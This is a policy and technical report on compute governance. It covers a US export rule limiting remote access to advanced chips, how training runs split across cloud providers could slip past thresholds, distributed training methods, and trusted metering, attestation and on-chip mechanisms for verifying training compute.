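| 20,000 | 1,000 | Yes (15.8 million) | No |
| 20,000 | 600 | No (9.5 million) | No |

A provider needs the same records for both tests, plus the data centre's total capacity for the older one. A customer's share of that capacity is a poor guide to how much training the customer can do. The company in the first row could rent the same 600 chips in a larger data centre, with the same computing power, and meet neither test.

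### Finding out who the customer is

Identifying the customer is the difficult part of applying the limit. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as it did in the 2024 proposal. Under that proposal, a provider would have had to know that a foreign customer was training a large model. A chip seller now has to know that a data centre is supplying a certain amount of computing power to certain companies, which is much easier to establish from a lease.

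A seller can't see who rents its chips after delivery, so the bureau expects the seller to find out how the data centre checks its customers and to keep the evidence. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the seller has "knowledge", unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead with the sale. A data centre that knows too little about its customers may therefore be unable to buy chips.

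Providers must also check whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control a customer, directly or indirectly. According to the National Law Review article, the bureau wants to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule by spinning off foreign subsidiaries. If a Chinese investor owns 40 per cent of a company based in Singapore, the provider would have to record the stake, even though the company may not be restricted under the headquarters test. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reads the rule more broadly than other law firms do, describing the licence requirement itself as covering companies with owners in restricted countries. A cautious provider might refuse a customer like the Singapore company.

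Indirect access is even harder for providers to identify. Katten explains that the rule also covers a customer outside the restricted countries if it trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company. Suppose a start-up in Dubai rents 1,000 H100s to run a language model and sells access to it to a Chinese bank. The provider's records contain the start-up's name and the number of chips, but not the bank's name. The provider would have to ask the start-up about its customers, and would have few ways to check the answer.

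Sellers must also warn buyers that later renting more than the limit to restricted companies will require a licence. Katten advises providers to write contracts that prohibit restricted use and resale and let the provider audit customers and cut them off.

A separate part of the rule gives the government more direct information about hardware. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion too high. They do not need one if the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary, but they must then report each transaction by the first business day of the following month. These reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, the quantity and the TPP, according to a second National Law Review (2026) article. The bureau could use these figures to estimate how much computing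 power American companies have installed in the five countries, but not to identify who rents it.

### The exemption for recommender systems

A restricted company can exceed the limit without a licence if it uses the computing power only for a commercial recommender system, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. Online shops and social media companies run these systems on a very large scale, and the bureau says the systems do not pose the same threat to national security. To apply this exception, a provider has to know both how many chips its customer is using and what it is using them for.

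The definition covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. Katten adds that a system does not qualify if it generates text, images, audio, video or software. A shopping service that ranked products and also wrote a short summary of each would therefore probably not qualify.

To use the exemption, the supplier must file information with the bureau, including the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks the supplier carried out. The supplier would have to rely mainly on what the customer says the chips are for. Katten recommends that providers obtain written statements from customers about how they will use the chips, including whether they will train models. An honest statement would establish the intended use when the customer signs it, but the "exclusively used" condition continues to apply,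 and the customer could later load different software.

Outside measurements would help less in identifying the type of model than in detecting training. A recommender also has to be trained, so a provider that could perfectly distinguish training from inference still could not tell whether a customer was training a permitted recommender or a prohibited chatbot. Even Alibaba relied on its own departments to say what types of model they were running, though it had much more access to their work than a cloud provider has to a customer's.

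A customer could evade the limit by lying about what it will use the chips for. If a Chinese company said it was renting 10,000 H100s for a recommender system but trained a language model on them at 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform 10^26 operations in about 293 days. The provider's billing records would look the same either way. Auditing the customer's code and job logs would be a better check, if the contract allowed it.

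The exemption for recommenders is also hard to apply to mixed use. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s and uses 1,500 for a recommender and 500 for a customer-service chatbot. The 500 alone are within the limit, but the full 2,000 exceed it. WilmerHale says the exemption applies when the data centre supplies computing power "only" for a recommender, which suggests the retailer would need a licence. A cautious provider would put the chatbot in a separate, unlinked data centre.

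Katten also found a contradiction in the rule. The text of the regulation exempts recommender systems, but the introduction says that operators already serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. The text of a US regulation normally takes precedence over its introduction, but Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### Whether the bureau may regulate rented computing power

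The bureau had said for years that renting out computing power was not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. The bureau reasoned that a customer who rents a distant machine receives only the results of a computation, and that the provider does not ship hardware or send controlled software or technology.

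The new rule regulates the chips instead of directly declaring computing power an export. It makes the licence depend on what the chips' owner does with them, as export law already does for other sensitive goods. The legal basis for this seems fairly strong for new sales, because the bureau can refuse to let a chip leave the country if it expects the buyer to use it in a prohibited way. It is weaker for chips that have been in a foreign data centre for years, because the bureau has to call it a transfer when their owner merely accepts a new customer. WilmerHale notes that, for data centres already serving restricted companies, the bureau does not identify which existing prohibition the required licence would lift.

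The bureau also claims that some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023. On its reading, selling chips to a data centre in a third country "for an entity" in China was a violation if the Chinese company was the main remote user. It encourages companies that did this to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable", and Katten advises companies to speak to a lawyer before disclosing anything. Companies could reasonably have believed that renting out computing power was allowed, because the bureau had told them in 2009 and 2014 that it was not an export.

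The Remote Access Security Act would give the government a firmer legal basis for controlling remote access. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on exports of sensitive goods, does not explicitly address remote access. The bill would provide for control of it under that law. Senators McCormick and Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025, and the House passed its version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

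According to WilmerHale, the bureau had supported the bill, apparently believing that it needed new powers. A company challenging the November rule in court could cite that support as evidence that the bureau lacks those powers. In late November 2026, the bill was still waiting for a Senate vote. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

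### The government's reasons and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to limit restricted companies' ability both to train advanced models and to run them, because such models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule therefore doesn't need to distinguish training from inference. A Chinese company that uses 1,000 H100s only to run a chatbot needs a licence, as the bureau intended. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as bringing controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. It adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue it.

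John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule as a way to close dangerous loopholes, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and said the rule broke understandings between the two countries.

WilmerHale considers the threshold "notably low", and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on both the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027. Preventing a training run of 10^26 operations does not require such a low limit. A company renting ten times the limit, or 7,580 H100s, would still need more than a year to complete that run at 40 per cent utilisation. The limit makes more sense as a restriction on running models, or as a margin of safety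 against companies that rent from several data centres. Four racks of Nvidia's B300s are enough to require a licence, so relatively small cloud companies have to carry out the same checks as the largest.

### Nvidia's limit and the first weeks of the rule

Nvidia had begun restricting its customers' business with China before the government acted. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia had told cloud companies during the summer to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue from customers outside China. The condition applied worldwide, but only to future contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff gave it verbally. The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* adds that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

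Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. The company argued in a statement that clouds around the world should use American chips, because customers of clouds that rely on foreign chips will use foreign models and applications too. The argument applies equally to the government's rule, since a provider that cannot rent Nvidia's chips to Chinese companies has a reason to buy other chips for them, though how quickly it could do so depends on the supply of suitable chips.

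Nvidia's condition, like the bureau's older test, limits the Chinese share of a provider's business, not the amount of computing power it rents to Chinese companies. A provider with 100,000 H100s could have rented 49,000 to Chinese companies, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 60 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Reports differ on what Nvidia measured. TechRadar refers to revenue, while CNBC reported that Nvidia would not sell to companies renting more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. A provider that charged Chinese customers higher prices could pass a test based on GPUs but fail one based on revenue.

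After the November rule, some sellers of Nvidia's chips told neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, that they would stop supplying any that rented capacity to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report citing two people familiar with the matter. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, notes that this is stricter than Nvidia's own condition. It is also stricter than the law, which would let a neocloud rent 700 H100s in a large data centre to a Chinese company without a licence. A complete ban is easier for sellers to check because they don't have to add up TPP, decide which sites are linked or judge whether a system is really a recommender. The burden falls largely on Chinese companies whose use is legal.

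Neoclouds bear some of the burden too. They have to keep expensive chips busy to pay for them, and a Singapore-based provider quoted by TechRadar said that finding enough customers outside China and the United States had become difficult. Singh also reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that Nvidia has warned its customers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose cloud providers and their customers to legal action.

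By 26 November, sellers had put thousands of B300s up for sale, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, and Asian data centres were looking for American customers. Stan reports that rental prices for B300s had fallen by about 7 per cent in a month. The rule had been in force for only a week of that month, so it can't have caused the whole fall unless buyers and sellers anticipated it.

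## Developers that use several providers or own their data centres

Under the US export rule, a restricted company can rent chips up to the limit at each of several unconnected sites, and each operator may see only its own share of the computing. Any rule on training compute that relies on one provider's records has the same weakness. The leading American developers either rent from several companies at once or train on chips owned by their own corporate group.

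### Who uses the chips and who owns them

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference. It converts different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% interval | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Several outside providers |
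| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Several outside providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own group |

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI together account for about half of this compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave. In 2024, Heim and colleagues could still describe OpenAI as Microsoft's partner and Anthropic as a partner of Amazon and Google.

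One ordinary reason for a developer to add suppliers is that it needs more computing power. OpenAI's compute rose from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, and a single supplier might have struggled to build that fast. Using several suppliers also gives a developer more bargaining power and some protection against outages.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. In *Who owns the world's compute?*, it estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from the company's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half its data-centre revenue, then uses analysts' figures to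 divide that half among them.

The same company can be a developer, a provider and another provider's customer. Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other businesses and its cloud customers, and also rents capacity from SpaceX. Meta has also signed deals to rent chips, and Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

When a developer uses several cloud providers, one provider's records of its usage can be misleading even if they are accurate. For example, a developer might run its chatbot at one provider, its experiments at a second and its final training run at a third. The first provider would see only steady inference and have no reason to suspect a frontier training run, while the third might consider the developer too small a customer to matter.

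It can also be unclear which company a chip-hour should be attributed to. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own products. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, whereas OpenAI did not before 2026. Including or excluding this compute could change the estimates for these developers by 10 to 25 per cent. A regulator adding up several providers' records would need a rule for such cases, and would need to avoid counting chips twice when one cloud company rents them from another and sublets them.

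### Totals, rates and divided runs

Bank customers sometimes split a large transaction into several small ones so that none triggers an automatic report to the authorities, a practice called structuring. Heim and colleagues warn that developers could split training runs among cloud providers in the same way. A developer that uses three providers for commercial reasons leaves the same records as one that is trying to hide, so a rule that required proof of intent would miss many divided runs.

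A law could set a trigger on the total number of operations, on the rate, or on both. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days has an average rate of

10^26 ÷ 7,776,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations a second.

The table applies both triggers to a run of about 1.05 × 10^26 operations on H100s at 34 per cent utilisation.

| How the developer rents the chips | Total at each provider | Rate at each provider | Above 10^26? | Above 1.3 × 10^19 a second? |
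|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 chips at one provider for 90 days | 1.05 × 10^26 | 1.35 × 10^19 | Yes | Yes |
| 40,000 chips at each of three providers in turn, for 30 days each | 0.35 × 10^26 | 1.35 × 10^19 | No | Yes |
| 13,333 chips at each of three providers at the same time, for 90 days | 0.35 × 10^26 | 0.45 × 10^19 | No | No |
| 20,000 chips at one provider for 180 days | 1.05 × 10^26 | 0.67 × 10^19 | Yes | No |

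A trigger based on the rate of computing use detects a developer that moves from provider to provider, and one based on total use detects a developer that trains slowly. Neither detects a developer that uses three providers at the same time unless someone combines the three providers' records.

A developer can easily move a training run between cloud providers by saving the model at one and copying it to the next. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, which a connection of 2 gigabits per second can transfer in under an hour. The other data that training software saves can be several times larger, but copying it would still take only hours.

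A provider can apply the rate trigger when the customer signs the lease, but the trigger is of little use for the largest developers. At 34 per cent utilisation, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would have performed computation at about 45 times the trigger rate, whether or not OpenAI was training a new model.

### How far training across sites has come

A developer that uses three providers at the same time has to train one model on chips in different places. Google had already trained a model across several sites by the time Heim and colleagues described frontier training as taking place at a single site. *Gemini* (2023) describes training Gemini Ultra on TPUs in multiple data centres, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same for its successors, which were trained on several pods (groups) of 8,960 TPUs each. Two of these pods running at 34 per cent utilisation for 90 days would perform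 about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, about twice the EU's threshold.

Microsoft has connected data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* presents the dedicated network between them as a way to train models on a new scale, and TechInformed reports that the network serves OpenAI as well as Microsoft's own teams. Microsoft's account describes what the network is for, so it is weaker evidence than Google's reports on finished models.

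Google and Microsoft each control the data centres they connect, so each company's own records cover the whole of a run spread across them. Heim and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward for a provider to detect such a run, and the US export rule already counts "linked data centers" together. A run spread over several companies is harder to detect, and the companies may have only ordinary internet connections between them.

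A family of methods called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, makes this more practical. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange results after every step. With DiLoCo, each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it on its own data for a number of steps before the sites compare notes. If θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of a round and θ₁, θ₂ and so on for the sites' copies at the end, the sites calculate

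**Δ = average of (θ − θ₁), (θ − θ₂), …**

and use Δ to update the shared model. The simplest update subtracts Δ from θ, which is the same as averaging the copies. Exchanging results every 30 steps instead of every step cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of 30.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, describes a way to train a model across several sites without making them wait for one another. A central program combines whatever updates have arrived and leaves out sites that are slow or broken. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, with each chip failing about once a year, 88 per cent of the computing time was useful, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that can continue without its failed parts. The real experiments used thousands of chips. Models with up to 9 billion parameters did about as well as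 conventionally trained ones, and the method worked with two types of TPU in the same run.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which Douillard says existing links between data centres can usually provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods over the same distance.

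The largest experiment with separate owners trained a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, let anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s join over the internet without prior approval. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. In each round, participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model, rounded to two bits each, and saved the rest for later rounds. This made the messages more than 146 times smaller.

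Each exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. Lidin and colleagues call this figure utilisation, but estimating compute requires a different figure, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. In each round, a participant processed about 11.8 million tokens, which takes around 5.1 × 10^18 operations. Eight B200s at their 16-bit peak could have performed 2.3 × 10^19 operations during a round, so utilisation in the usual sense was about 22 per cent. That is within Epoch AI's range for ordinary pre-training.

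The next table estimates the training compute of several distributed runs by multiplying parameters by tokens by six. Lidin and colleagues use INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience for comparison. Both are earlier runs conducted over the internet and open only to approved participants.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's longest reported Decoupled DiLoCo test | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3.0 × 10^22 | 1/3,300 |
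| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 1/1,700 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1/350 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/210 |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2, a model of similar size trained in an ordinary data centre on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6. Llama 2 was long out of date by 2026, so the comparison shows that distributed training can produce a sound model, but not that it can produce a frontier one.

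### How many providers a hidden run would need

Heim and colleagues doubt that developers could hide a frontier training run by dividing it among providers. They assume that each new generation of models takes about ten times as much compute as the last, and that regulators set the threshold slightly above the compute used to train current models. To keep each share below the threshold, a developer would then have to find more than ten providers with enough chips and split the run among them without anyone noticing.

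A developer that wants to keep its use of each provider below a threshold of 10^26 operations would need at least ten providers for a run of 10^27 operations. It would need five or six for a run the size of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, and only two for a run of 1.5 × 10^26. Training runs also don't always grow tenfold from one generation to the next, as GPT-5 shows.

Capable providers are also easier to find than they were. Performing 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 38,000 H100s. That would have been more than a third of all the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2023, but only about 2 per cent of what it used two years later. A share of a training run just below the threshold is now a modest order for a large cloud company. Epoch AI gives six examples of companies that rent compute to the leading developers, including SpaceX.

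The published experiments give Heim and colleagues more support. To perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, a project like Covenant-72B would need around 3,200 participants instead of 20, each with eight B200s. Each Covenant-72B participant downloads the changes from all the others, so each would download about 160 times as much data per round. A developer could avoid this with fewer, larger sites, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a run near 10^26 operations across unrelated providers.

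This reply is therefore fairly strong when a developer tries to go far beyond the threshold by using several providers at once. It is much weaker when the developer is only slightly above the threshold, or switches from one provider to the next, since switching requires no new training method.

### Adding the records together

The most direct solution is for every provider to report its large customers to a public authority, which would add up the figures. Reporting only on suspicion, as Heim and colleagues prefer, would not work for a run split among several providers at once, because no provider would see anything suspicious. The authority would need routine reports with a lower threshold. To detect a 90-day run of 10^26 operations split evenly among ten providers, it would need reports on customers with as few as 3,800 H100s, many of whom would only be running chatbots.

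Reporting to an authority raises fewer problems under competition law than sharing data among rivals, because no cloud company sees another's customers. Published totals could still reveal those customers, because the market has so few large companies. Confidentiality is the bigger problem, because the authority's database would show how much compute each developer had and where it had rented it, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would want to know. The database would also lack data from providers outside the authority's jurisdiction.

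Alternatively, providers could use cryptography to compare records among themselves. Private set intersection, which Egan and Heim proposed, would show only which customers two providers have in common. That means little when the leading developers routinely rent from several companies, so the providers would also have to add up each shared customer's compute. Cryptographic methods can add private numbers without revealing them, but they can't link differently named subsidiaries of the same developer, so every provider would first have to identify customers' owners in the same way.

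Even an encrypted sum can reveal too much if a developer has only two suppliers and both learn its total, because each can subtract its own figure to find out how much the other has sold. Suppliers could use this to set prices or divide up customers, which antitrust law is meant to prevent. It would be safer for the system to report only whether the developer had passed the threshold, and only to the regulator.

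Heim and colleagues describe a register in which companies report each sale and transfer of advanced chips. It would show who owns the chips but not who is using them, so an authority could not use it to add up a developer's rented compute. The authority could, however, use it to check whether the providers' reports were complete. If the register listed 100,000 H100s for a provider whose reports accounted for 70,000, the authority could ask about the other 30,000.

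A register based on sales would miss a large group of chips, because Google mostly keeps the TPUs it designs. These TPUs provide about three-quarters of Google's compute and nearly a fifth of all the compute that Epoch AI counts as sold since 2022. The register would therefore have to record their manufacture too. It would also contain trade secrets, since a company's purchases show how fast it is expanding, and the locations of its chips could help thieves or saboteurs. Rivals should therefore have no access to individual entries.

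The register would need a low minimum size to cover projects like Covenant-72B. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites a proposal by Scher and colleagues to make owners report hardware equivalent to more than 16 H100s. Covenant-72B's participants would have had to report their eight B200s, which are equivalent to about 18 H100s, but with seven each they would have been just under the limit. The paper also describes a simulator that estimates how efficiently developers could train on groups of chips too small to be reported.

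### When the developer and the provider are one company

Combining providers' records does not help when a developer trains on its own chips. Google's schedulers record the company's use of its machines in great detail, but Google decides which figures outsiders see. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and provider in the same company have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports, because both gain from rapid progress in AI. They would not exempt such a company from its duties because it classes its use as internal or says it has no customer.

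A close partnership can create a similar incentive to falsify figures, for example when a cloud company has invested in the developer it supplies. In that case it helps if the developer uses several suppliers, because although their records are harder to add up, the developer would have to persuade all of them to falsify their figures.

Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections by the regulator, protection for whistleblowers, and rules modelled on those for corporations that own banks. Such rules could require a company's data centre business to be independent of its model development business, and could make its operating licence or access to advanced chips depend on compliance. They also say antitrust law might be used to limit the closest partnerships between developers and cloud companies.

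An auditor could begin with figures from outside the company, such as the chip maker's delivery records and the electricity supplier's meter readings. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI implies about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a site drawing 200 megawatts would have around 180,000 H100-equivalents. If the company's scheduler logs covered only 120,000, the auditor would want to know what the rest were used for. The ratio varies with the type of chip, so a small discrepancy would mean little. Google's TPUs are harder to check because Google is its own supplier, although the manufacturer would know how many it had delivered.

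An honest in-house record can be much more informative than a cloud provider's, because an auditor with access to the job logs and the staff could calculate a model's training compute according to the EU's rules. However, this would give the auditor access to some of the company's most valuable secrets. Heim and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

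Inspectors could count chips and check how they are connected, but they would learn only what was there on the day of the visit. Without a meter that the owner cannot alter, they would have to rely on the owner's logs for the time between visits.

Employees could fill some of these gaps. An employee might know that a manager had labelled a training run as inference, or split it among several projects to keep each total below a threshold. Legal protection makes it safer to come forward, but the employee must also know what the company told the regulator, and the engineers who run the training may never see the company's report.

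## Meters that a customer, a provider and a regulator could all trust

A company that trains on its own chips keeps its own usage logs. *Consumer Side Resource Accounting in the Cloud* points out that cloud companies also measure the usage they bill for, and that customers have no equivalent of the trusted meters that utilities supply. A customer might suspect its provider of charging for computation it never supplied. The provider cannot see the customer's work and has reason to doubt any counter the customer controls, and a regulator may doubt both. A meter that all three could trust would have to run on a machine that one of them owns, without letting that owner alter the reading.

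### Accounting that neither side can change

Computer scientists first worked on verifiable metering to address disputes over bills. *Verifiable Resource Accounting for Cloud Computing Services* (Sekar and Maniatis, 2011) proposes using trusted hardware to prove how much a customer has consumed, down to processor cycles. In 2013, Chen and colleagues presented ALIBI, a small monitor that runs beneath the provider's software and reports the memory and processor cycles each virtual machine receives. The customer has to trust the monitor and the hardware, but not the provider's hypervisor.

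Later systems moved the accounting into a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Intel's version for ordinary processors is Software Guard Extensions (SGX), and each protected area is called an enclave. *VERICOUNT* (Tople, Park and colleagues, 2019) used SGX to build a neutral record for settling disputes, since customers and providers both gain from misstating use.

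*AccTEE* (Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues, 2019) counts the instructions that a program carries out. The customer first translates the program into WebAssembly, a format that runs the same way on different machines. WebAssembly code consists of blocks that always run from beginning to end, so a tool only has to add one step at the end of each block, which raises a counter by the number of instructions in the block. A block of five instructions that runs 1,000 times adds 5,000. The program runs inside an enclave that the provider cannot reach into, and the customer's code cannot reach the counter. The enclave also records the memory used and the bytes sent and received.

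Goltzsche and colleagues metered instructions rather than time because SGX has no reliable clock. A request for the time passes through software that the provider controls, which can delay the answer and make a job appear longer than it was. They argue that VERICOUNT relied on this clock and so would let a dishonest provider overcharge. Compute thresholds refer to operations, which can be counted without a clock, but a protected record of chip-hours would need a better one.

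Counting added 4 per cent on average, and 9 per cent at most, to the running time of 29 test programs, and up to 10 per cent in tests of practical applications. The enclave slowed programs much more. Programs inside it took 2.1 times as long on average as they did without any protection, largely because it had only 93 megabytes of usable memory. Goltzsche and colleagues assume that Intel's hardware works as intended, and set aside side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as timing. AccTEE demonstrates the principle on an ordinary processor, but it doesn't show how much the same protection would slow the accelerators that do nearly all the arithmetic in frontier training.

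### How attestation works

A regulator far from the data centre needs some assurance that the right metering program is running. Attestation provides it through a signed statement from the hardware:

1. The hardware loads the program into protected memory and calculates a measurement, a short code that would change if anybody altered the program.
2. The hardware signs the measurement, together with any data the program attaches, such as a running total.
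3. The regulator checks the signature with the manufacturer's help, which confirms that a genuine chip produced it.
4. The regulator calculates the measurement of the published program for itself and compares the two codes.

If the codes match, the attached total came from that program. A developer could therefore report 3.6 × 10^25 operations and reveal nothing else about its model. But the total covers only the machines that ran the meter, and a published program can still miscount.

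### What Nvidia's protected GPUs can prove

Nvidia introduced a trusted execution environment for GPUs with the H100 generation. The GPU works with a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, and the hardware encrypts everything that passes between them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory and does not protect NVLink traffic between GPUs, so a group of H100s has to exchange data through the main processor. The Blackwell generation encrypts both the memory and the NVLink traffic.

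*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the attestation. Intel's processor signs a measurement of the virtual machine, the GPU supplies its own report, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after both pass the check. This shows customers that genuine, protected hardware is running the software they chose, but not how many operations that software performed.

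The chain also covers only one server. A training run on 20,000 GPUs, with eight in each server, would need 2,500 valid sets of reports, evidence that those servers, and no others, took part, and encryption for the network between them. The published tests are much smaller. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), for example, measures inference on one H100, which is a poor guide to a training run whose chips continually exchange results.

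Encryption could make ordinary metering worse, because the driver that reads a GPU's counters would run inside the protected virtual machine, where the provider cannot see or check it. The provider would still have its records of chip-hours, power and the volume of network traffic. Goltzsche and colleagues point out that the provider has no reason to trust a count made inside the protected area, and the customer has no reason to trust one made outside. An attested meter would solve this problem, because both could inspect the program that did the counting.

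Heim and colleagues expect that, with further research, providers could use the same technique to offer confidential computing services that let customers prove more than their total computing use. Customers could show what type of data they trained on, or that they ran a particular safety test, while keeping the data secret.

### Proving how a model was trained

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for showing that a developer had carried out no forbidden training run. It has three parts:

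- Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model parameters in the chip's memory.
- The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
- Governments track the supply of chips, so that a developer cannot hide some of them.

An inspector picks chips at random and reads their logs. For each snapshot recorded there, the developer has to produce the matching transcript, and the two sides then repeat some of the training to check that it produces that snapshot. They can compare hashes, short codes calculated from the files, so the inspector does not have to take the model away. A snapshot without a valid transcript would be evidence of a hidden training run.

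Random sampling keeps the number of inspections low. If a hidden run used 1 per cent of a developer's chips, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one from the run is about 1 − 0.99^*n*. That chance reaches 95 per cent at around 300 chips, however many the developer owns. If the run used 10 per cent of the chips, a sample of 29 would be enough. This assumes that every chip is on the inspector's list and that each chip in the hidden run saved at least one snapshot.

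A dishonest developer could instead forge the transcript. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud address this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Their scheme makes the developer commit in advance to the random numbers it will use, so it cannot choose convenient ones afterwards. It also checks the transcript against intermediate versions of the model. A model does unusually well for a while on data it has just seen, so if an intermediate version shows no such advantage on the data listed for that stage, the transcript is probably false. Their tests caught all the attacks then known from earlier work on proofs of training.

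The verifier has to repeat only part of the training, but repeating even 1 per cent of a frontier run of 10^26 operations would take about 826,000 H100-hours at 34 per cent utilisation, or $1.7 million at $2 an hour. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 34 days. Both sides would have to trust that cluster, because it would handle the developer's data and model. Cryptographic proofs could avoid the repetition, but Shavit judged in 2023 that they were too inefficient for the largest models.

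### Counting inside the chip

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes secure meters that users can reset only under agreed conditions, such as the renewal of a licence. Today's performance counters lack this restriction.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three ways to build such a meter. The cheapest is to adapt the existing counters, but these would also be the easiest to defeat because they were designed for finding faults. The second is to scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to stop essential functions. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up about half a per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each one is exposed on the chip's surface. The third, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure,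 where it monitors all the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but a single successful attack would defeat the whole meter.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also describes a way to attribute operations to a model, which a scheduler's records cannot do reliably. Each FlexHEG guarantee processor would attach a receipt to the results it passes on, stating how much computation went into them. Tracing the receipts back to the start of training would give the model's total. The receipts have to list each source separately so that no work is counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 100 operations and sends its result to chips B and C, which perform 50 each and send their results to chip D. D's input took 200 operations, but if the receipts carried only totals, D would add 150 and 150 and get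 300, counting A's work twice.

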